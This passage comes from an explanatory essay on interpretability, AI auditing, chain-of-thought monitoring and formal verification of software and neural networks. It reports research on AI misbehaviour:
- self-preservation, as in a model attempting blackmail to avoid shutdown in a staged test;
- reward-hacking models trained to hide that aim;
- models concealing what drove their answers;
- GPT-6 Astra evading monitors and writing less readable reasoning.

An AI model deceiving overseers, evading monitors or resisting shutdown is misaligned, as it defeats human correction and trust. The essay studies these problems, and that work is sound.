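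But this evidence concerns only one short sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs therefore explain far less than a quarter of what the model does, though nobody has a reliable figure.

### Words the model could say but does not

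A method that requires less computation followed in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to write particular words. For each layer, they measured how slight changes in activity affect what the model is likely to write, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 passages. Averaging separates a general tendency to write a word from effects specific to one passage. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at any point into a ranked list of words, including words the model never writes.

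For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider". The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

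But these word patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and much of its behaviour does not depend on them. When given a passage in Spanish and asked for an author who wrote in that language, the model answered Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, it answered Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a word can appear in the list without affecting what the model does next.

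The researchers also used the lens to find traces of a planted aim in a model trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's internal lists even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in those of a comparison model. But the researchers knew which words to count because they already knew the aim. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

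Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Anthropic invited commentary from Nanda, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda writes there that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

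### When the auditor does not know the fault

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help an auditor who doesn't know in advance what a model is hiding. The researchers made 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question a model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

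With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internal activity. It used another AI to write many varied fragments of text for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised success on the easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but sparse dictionaries gave little benefit on any of them.

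A stronger auditor might do better, since Haiku is a small model. But the test was also lenient, because the auditor had ten guesses and every model had a fault. With no sound models included, the test doesn't show how often the auditor would report a fault in one. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained with documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained with example conversations and the stronger training against admitting the fault.

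Planted faults may also be easier to read than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

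The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse dictionaries. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever included an explicit statement that one caused the other. For the tool that describes activity in plain English, such a statement appeared for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

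This is a serious result for step 2 of the argument, which concerns prediction, but it is narrower than it may look. The predictor could read the activity but not alter it, and the Dallas explanation was convincing because researchers had altered the activity. The researchers ruled out alterations here because making them would have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. They also did not test the Jacobian lens.

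The researchers found the causes by editing prompts and counting the results, at a cost of one or two dollars per investigation. This could somewhat reassure a regulator, because the method doesn't require understanding the model's weights. If the twelve-person firm's invoice agent paid a suspicious bill, an investigator could remove the word "urgent" from the email and run the agent again to see whether it still paid.

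### The reasoning a model writes down

Many recent models reason in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is good reason to expect this text to be informative, because a standard model does a fixed number of steps for each fragment it writes and can complete a long calculation only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Gurnee and colleagues found support for this when they suppressed the most active word patterns in Sonnet 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could rely partly on the written steps.

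The model may still leave out what determined its answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question, for example a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed its answer, and an honest account should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

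These were multiple-choice questions, where a model can use a hint without any working-out, so the figures may be too pessimistic for long tasks. But Karvonen and colleagues also ran their method on models that reason in writing, and found behaviours that arose naturally, without planted hints, whose cause the written reasoning did not reflect. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be even worse. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and found that it estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When asked how it had added them, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

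Written reasoning is thus much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will falsify a test result, its developer has a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the agent won't.

Written reasoning has also become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability, roughly how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning, had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model's technical report, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contained. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1 per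 cent for such control and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra sometimes avoided its monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so.

OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from such artificial tests, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but the same result would have been more encouraging one model earlier. If the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less, though misbehaviour in its actions would still be visible.

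Critics also worried about Astra's design. It is a looped model, which passes its activity through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next fragment of text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Whether this caused the fall in monitorability is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

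### The goal for 2027

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. If researchers achieved this, step 2 would be much weaker, because a developer could find a dangerous tendency before the model acted on it.

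The 2026 results do not suggest that the goal is close. In AuditBench, the best tool missed 42 per cent of faults in a model much weaker than frontier models. But researchers have made real progress since 2025. The Jacobian lens takes little compute, and researchers outside Anthropic can use it on open-weight models. Explanations that are incomplete or sometimes wrong can also be useful if someone checks them. A doctor can act on an X-ray without a full theory of the body, and an auditor who gets five leads from a tool, four of them false, may still find a fault that ordinary tests missed.

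An objection that is harder to answer is that no inspection can show that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that an auditor detects 58 per cent of the faulty models and never raises a false alarm. The auditor will pass 942 models, of which 42 are faulty. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, which is useful but still leaves too much risk if a fault could cause a catastrophe.

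Amodei could reply that he promised to detect most problems, not to prove that there are none. An auditor who found 95 per cent of faults would reduce the remaining chance of a fault to about 0.6 per cent, and society accepts comparable uncertainty in medical screening. This reply seems right if the auditor knows the detection rate, but researchers can measure that rate only on faults they already know about, most of which they planted themselves. They cannot tell how many natural faults a method misses if no other method finds them either.

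Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens is enough for monitoring. A harmful habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the word patterns, as writing in Spanish does, or it might involve an idea that no single word describes.

Examining a model's internals can at least show that a good result on a behavioural test was misleading. The same researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged office where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown, and it did so in none of 180 runs. They then suppressed internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which made the model much less likely to remark that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Customers do not use the altered model, so this 7 per cent rate does not predict how the released model would behave, but it shows that the first 180 runs had not ruled out the tendency.

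Training can also change what researchers can see in a model. In AuditBench, models trained more strongly not to confess their hidden behaviours were harder to audit, although they kept those behaviours. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles if someone interrupted it. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" then became more active inside the model even when nobody interrupted, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed those word patterns, the score rose to 0.22, so the internal change had affected the model's behaviour.

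The next developer's model might produce the same words without being honest, particularly if the developer trained it until the lens showed nothing wrong. The usual remedy is to keep some measurements out of training so that they remain an independent check. OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of its research, and that Astra shows the need for audits that don't depend on readable reasoning. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept those measurements out of training unless it discloses how it trained the model, and California's law lets the developer decide how much of that to describe.

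## What can formal verification prove about ordinary software?

Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, which tests and audits cannot do. It works best on ordinary software, whose rules people have written as code. Engineers have used it on the core of an operating system that now runs in electric cars, and on a tool for building aircraft software. Verification takes a lot of work, though AI is reducing that work, and it guarantees only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

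### Proving a bank transfer correct

A verification has three parts besides the specification. A model describes mathematically what each instruction does when the computer runs it. A proof shows that, according to the model, the program always meets the specification. A small program called a checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

Suppose a bank wants a program that moves an amount m from account A to account B. The specification assumes that no balance is negative beforehand. It requires that no balance is negative afterwards, and that the total of all balances stays the same. A programmer writes this:

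1. Read A's balance, x, and B's balance, y.
2. If x is less than m, stop without changing anything.
3. Set A's balance to x − m, then set B's balance to y + m.

To prove that the total stays the same, let r be the sum of all the other balances. The total is x + y + r before the transfer and (x − m) + (y + m) + r after it, which is the same number. A's balance can't become negative, because the program reaches step 3 only if x is at least m. This argument uses letters instead of particular amounts, so it covers more cases than a tester could try.

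The proof fails at B's balance. The programmer must show that y + m is not negative, but knows only that y is not negative. The failed proof reveals a real bug. Suppose A has $10 and B has $20, and A's owner asks to transfer −$50. Because 10 is not less than −50, the program makes the transfer, which raises A to $60 and leaves B at −$30. The programmer has to add a rule that refuses negative amounts.

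The checker would also reject the argument about the total, which holds only if A and B are different accounts. If a customer with $100 transfers $40 to herself, the program sets her balance to $60 and then to $140, which adds $40 to the total. Once the program also refuses such transfers, the checker accepts the proof.

Even then, the proof applies to the real program only as far as the model matches it. This model treats balances as whole numbers that can grow without limit, but a computer that stores each balance in 32 bits can typically count only to 2,147,483,647. In cents, that is about $21.5 million, and a deposit that goes over the limit may turn the balance into a large negative number. The model also ignores that two transfers might run at once and overwrite each other's results. If a programmer adds these facts to the model, the proof will fail again until the program handles them.

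Suppose a bank employee uses the corrected program to move $90 from a pensioner's account to his own. The total stays the same and no balance is negative, so the program has met its specification. The bank forgot to include a requirement that the account owner give permission. A program that never moves any money would also meet the specification. Similarly, Leroy notes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler counts as verified even if it rejects every program and is therefore useless.

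Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the programmer has to prove a property of only one program. Finding a proof may take years, but a computer can check it quickly. Leroy describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys some rule, and the customer runs the checker. The customer has to trust the checker but not the supplier. A regulator could do the same, though it would still have to choose the rule. It would then learn more from the proof than from most of the documents that disclosure laws now require.

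### The system right and the right system

The pensioner lost her money through a failure of validity. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sums up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" It also lists two other problems, security against manipulation and human control of a system that turns out to be wrong. Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter based on this agenda.

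Russell and colleagues wrote the typical verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions ϕ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A verified program can therefore do harm if the assumptions ϕ are false, as when a balance outgrows the computer's memory, or if the requirements ψ are wrong or incomplete, as they were for the pensioner. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so its designers should have specified a clean floor instead.

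Engineers cannot formally verify that a specification is desirable, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. They can only prove further facts about it, such as that no customer can move another customer's money, and check whether any important requirement is still missing. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

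### An operating-system kernel

Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, created a microkernel called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel made as small as possible by moving jobs such as running the network card into ordinary programs. In their 2009 paper *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

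The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract gives the result of each operation but not how the kernel achieves it. For example, it allows the kernel to run any task that is ready next. The second description adds the method, which in this case is to take tasks in order of priority. The third is the C program itself. The team proved that the C program does only what the second description allows, and that the second description allows only what the abstract one does. Within certain limits, anything they prove about the abstract description therefore also holds for the C code.

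The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, and its proof was 200,000 lines long. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went to seL4 itself and the rest to tools that other projects could reuse. Excluding the tools, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel.

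The team proved that, as long as their assumptions held, the kernel would never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever requests other programs made. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. Many were simple slips. In one place, the code checked for the wrong value to see whether a device was waiting for attention, although it used the right value nearly everywhere else. Klein and colleagues concluded that normal testing probably misses more of these obvious faults than people expect.

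Klein and colleagues claimed that they could "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". If step 2 of the argument covers all powerful software, their kernel, seL4, refutes it, subject to the assumptions of the proof. The kernel has little bearing on step 2 if that step covers only trained models and very large programs.

The team made substantial assumptions. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code worked correctly. They also relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that manage the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that separate tools now prove that the compiled program matches the verified C code, so the team no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct.

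The proofs now run to well over a million lines and cover several types of processor. They also show that the seL4 kernel can stop one program from reading or altering another's data without authorisation. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its cars since 2024. But when Heiser wrote in March 2026, the verification still applied only to a single processor core, and it did not rule out programs leaking secrets through how long their operations take.

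The notes for version 16 of seL4 (2026), released on 22 July, describe a critical bug that affected even verified versions of the kernel. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory no longer in use. The proof did not catch this because it assumed that cache maintenance worked. The bug was present in every earlier version for those processors, in an area that the 2009 paper had listed as unproved.

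So a machine with a verified kernel can still crash. But the proof's list of assumptions shows engineers where to look for faults, which passing tests would not do. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17 of seL4 followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems that this release fixed.

### A compiler, and the bugs that random testing found

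A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the original code may not hold for the program that runs. Leroy and his colleagues in France therefore built CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, with a proof that its output behaves as the source code prescribes. According to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), the verified part contains 50,000 lines of code and proof and took four person-years.

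CompCert translates a program in many small passes, and the team could prove each one correct separately. For some passes, they left the translation code unverified and wrote a second program, a validator, that checks each result. They then only had to prove that the validator never accepts a wrong translation. This saves work when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two compilers that much of the world's software depends on. Every compiler crashed on a valid program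 at least once and silently produced wrong code at least once.

The researchers found bugs in CompCert too. Six were in the front end, the part that reads the programmer's code, which Leroy's team had not verified. Another problem came from the model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The researchers found none of the kind of bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where the code is rearranged to run faster. After Leroy extended the proof, the researchers spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and could not make it produce wrong code.

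This comparison is some of the best evidence for verification, because the people looking for the bugs had not written the proof. It also shows why testing is still necessary. John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, points out that to be confident in CompCert, people also have to know that its mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor are right. Comparing its output with that of other compilers is one way to check.

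Version 3.17 of CompCert came out in February 2026. In March the compiler was qualified for use on software for a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification. The project's website calls the qualification "a huge effort", so it took a lot of work even with a finished proof.

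### When AI writes the code and the proof

Since 2025, AI systems have been writing code faster than people can review it, as in Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. A careful reviewer gets through perhaps 300 lines an hour, so 10,000 lines written overnight by an agent would take more than 33 hours to review. A firm can hire more reviewers, skip some of the review or have another AI do it. It can also use formal verification, in which people review the specification and a checker determines whether the code meets it.

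Formally verifying software was rarely practical when experts had to write the proofs by hand. But AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects every wrong attempt. A lawyer has to notice when a chatbot invents a legal precedent, whereas the checker catches an invented step in a proof automatically, and the AI can try again, a thousand times if necessary.

In 2025, the results depended heavily on how much of the work the AI had to do. *VERINA* (Zhe Ye and colleagues, May 2025) tested language models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The best model wrote a correct program for well over half of the tasks and a correct specification for about half, but it produced a valid proof on the first attempt for fewer than one in twenty.

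*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Max Tegmark from the 2015 agenda, tested whether models could write a program and its proof from a specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many of the proof steps automatically, but only 27 per cent in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues also reported that on an older test, in which the program already exists and needs only a proof, the best Dafny score had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These were mostly short exercises, so the scores don't show whether a model could verify a kernel. The results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

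Larger projects followed in 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described one in his February essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* His colleague Kim Morrison had used Claude, a general-purpose model, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't show that the program makes files smaller or follows the standard zlib format, which users also need to know.

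The company Math, Inc. reported in early 2026 that its Gauss system had completed Lean proofs of the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proofs came to roughly 200,000 lines, about as long as the first seL4 proof. The two are not directly comparable, because mathematicians had already published the sphere-packing proofs and agreed on exactly what the theorems said. Most software has no existing proof to start from, and often no written specification. The AI results are therefore better evidence that proofs will become easy to produce than that verified software will become common.

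### What cheaper proofs would fix

The main practical objection to formal verification has been the effort it takes. According to Heiser, this effort rises with the square of the size of the specification. A specification ten times as long would therefore take about a hundred times the work, unless engineers could split it into independent parts. Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues added a feature that altered less than 5 per cent of seL4's code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Few companies that update their software every week could put in that much work.

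Cheaper proofs answer this objection, especially if an AI can repair a proof each time the code changes. Even at 2009 prices, verification could cost less than certification. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb that certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, a security standard with seven levels, costs $10,000 per line of code. That would be $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4, and they say it provides far less assurance than a proof. But a lower price may not be enough to make firms adopt verification, since they have less reason to produce a proof if they get no credit for it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a panel on why there is still resistance to requiring formal verification "in a meaningful way" in certification schemes and public policy.

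If proofs took less work, developers could also verify more of the software around a verified core. CompCert's developers verified more of the front end after Csmith found bugs there, and seL4's developers could do the same for start-up code and cache management. Heiser's group is building an operating system on seL4 from small modules, most of them under 500 lines. He reports early signs that automatic tools could verify modules of this size one at a time, since the kernel isolates them from each other. This work is becoming more urgent because AI also makes bugs easier to find, and attackers will look for them in the unverified code.

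A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as modelled. That condition fails if radiation flips a bit in memory, or if an attacker flips one by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Chip designers can verify a processor's design, but a proof about the design can't show that each chip left the factory without defects or will still work in ten years. Spare components and error-correcting memory make such failures rarer but do not rule them out.

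Nobody reads these proofs, but the checker examines every line. Klein and colleagues add that their proof tool can export its proofs for a second, simpler checker to confirm. The lack of human readers therefore matters less than the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis thought in 1979, when they argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read, discussed and used its proof, and that no one would do this for thousands of dull pages about a program.

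People still have to read the theorem and its assumptions. Proof tools often let an author mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and continue as if it existed. The seL4 team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. A software buyer can search for that word in seconds, but other shortcuts are harder to spot. An AI struggling to verify the bank transfer could assume that every amount is positive. The checker would accept the proof, but the bug would remain if bank customers could enter negative numbers.

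Making proofs easier to produce helps least with wrong or missing specifications, and could make that problem worse. When a proof takes 11 person-years, the people writing it think hard about what they are proving. If an AI can produce one overnight, a busy firm may let it write the specification too, without anyone deciding what the program ought to do. In the VERINA tests, the best model got the specification right only about half the time. People can check a short specification, but a complete one may be long. The abstract description of seL4 was 4,900 lines, even though that was only a third the length of the C code when both were written in the same notation.

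Regulators and customers may therefore do better to ask for proofs of a few short properties than for proof that a whole program is correct. An auditor could read the bank's two requirements in a minute and should notice that neither mentions the customer's permission.

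## Can a trained model or an AI agent be proved safe?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, partly because nobody has written down exactly what such a proof would have to show. Researchers can prove narrow facts about much smaller neural networks, for example that a slight change to a photograph will not change the label a network gives it. They can also prove that an agent will never take certain actions, by verifying the ordinary software its actions must pass through, without proving anything about the trained model itself.

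### A proof about a tiny network

A neural network has no readable rules to reason about, so a proof has to work from its arithmetic. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This network has two inputs, a and b, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose a and b always lie between 0 and 1, and a negative y would make a machine do something dangerous. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, has to account for every pair of inputs.

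The quickest approach is to work out the range of each unit separately. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. Therefore y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

These bounds are correct but too loose. y cannot equal −1, because a + b would have to be 0, which requires a = 0, and a − b would have to be 1, which requires a = 1. In his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Aws Albarghouthi admits that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" by including values that cannot occur, but adds that they work well in practice.

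A better method tracks how both units depend on a and b. When a − b lies between −1 and 1, the second ReLU's output never exceeds the straight line (a − b + 1)/2. Replacing the ReLU with that line shows that y is at least (a + 3b − 1)/2, which is never below −0.5. This bound is tighter, but it still does not rule out a negative y.

The verifier can finish the job by splitting the problem on the sign of a − b:

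- If a is at least b, the second ReLU leaves a − b unchanged, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b.
- If a is less than b, the second ReLU gives zero, so y = a + b.

Neither 2b nor a + b can be negative, so y never is. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

### Why the cases multiply

The first unit needed no split because a + b cannot be negative. But each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, as each yes-or-no setting does in ordinary software, so 300 such units can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually because many combinations are impossible and the straight-line bounds often settle a whole group of cases at once.

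Probably no method can quickly verify every neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. Each network can produce a forbidden output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was quick on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do this.

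The number of uncertain units also depends on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover. If a lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, then a − b is always positive, so the verifier needs no split. Proving something about all the images close to one photograph is therefore much easier than proving it about all images. A network's size alone matters less than one might expect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a tool, Relusplitter, that makes a property harder to prove by adding uncertain units to a network without changing its outputs.

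### From aircraft to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues made the first well-known advance with *Reluplex* (2017). They extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Their solver lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, notes that many problems need no splits. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the Reluplex researchers said that their solver could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

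They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. One of the ten properties they checked is that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers can therefore make the kind of prediction about these networks that step 2 of the argument rules out. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition still uses the same networks, but Ladner and colleagues gave each tool just under two minutes per question.

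The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting, much as in the example above. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is impressive, but the entrants proposed and voted for many of the problems themselves, so the tool may not settle the same share of other questions people might have about neural networks.

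The table compares some of the networks in Ladner and colleagues' report.

| Network | Approximate number of weights | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a small region around a sentence gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable advice in specified encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 70,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not alter its label |
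| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not alter the label |

A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of the largest of these. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison because they share their basic design with chatbots. A trillion-weight model is about 14 million times their size. Their designers kept them to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them, and they label only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Some researchers hope to close the gap by spreading a verification over many chips, as developers do in training. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes one such attempt. More chips help with larger networks, but they can't keep up with the number of cases, which doubles with each uncertain unit.

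Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though it then tends to be less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers labels 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of them, a verifier could also prove that the label stays correct if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are only 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Even with six networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

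People have to trust the verifiers too. The competition's organisers accept a tool's result that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and they do not yet require a proof that a separate checker could confirm. Eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and a tool called Agate 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds them.

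AI is also speeding up this research. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results. The organisers plan to demand checkable proofs in the long term, which becomes more important if people are going to rely on verifiers that AI wrote.

### What would the proof say?

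Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would need a property to prove. They can easily state one for image classifiers, since nearly everyone agrees that a tiny change in brightness should not make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It is much harder to say what a language model must never do.

One of the competition's sentence filters is meant to recognise when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine. A larger, unverified model first turns her sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers collect many rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use a verifier to check whether the filter labels every point in the box correctly. A proof that it does covers more than the rewordings they collected. But a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover anything the larger model does.

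A verifier also cannot check every possible prompt, for the reason given earlier. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read the answers must, in the worst case, try them all. To avoid this, it needs inputs with a known structure, such as commands in a fixed format. Another option is to limit how sharply any change in the input can alter the output, but the paper argues that such limits would also stop a model from focusing on the few words that matter, which many tasks require.

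"The model does no harm" has no agreed formal definition. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. A rule against false statements would permit the photograph, so a rule that excluded it would have to define "misleading". AI tools can translate plain English into formal language. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, these translations are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

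Harm also depends on what happens outside the model. The proof about ACAS Xu concerns a network's scores, and it assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft correctly and that the pilot follows the advice. A proof that the aircraft will not collide must also describe the sensors, the pilot and the air.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple and colleagues turned this idea into a research programme the next year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

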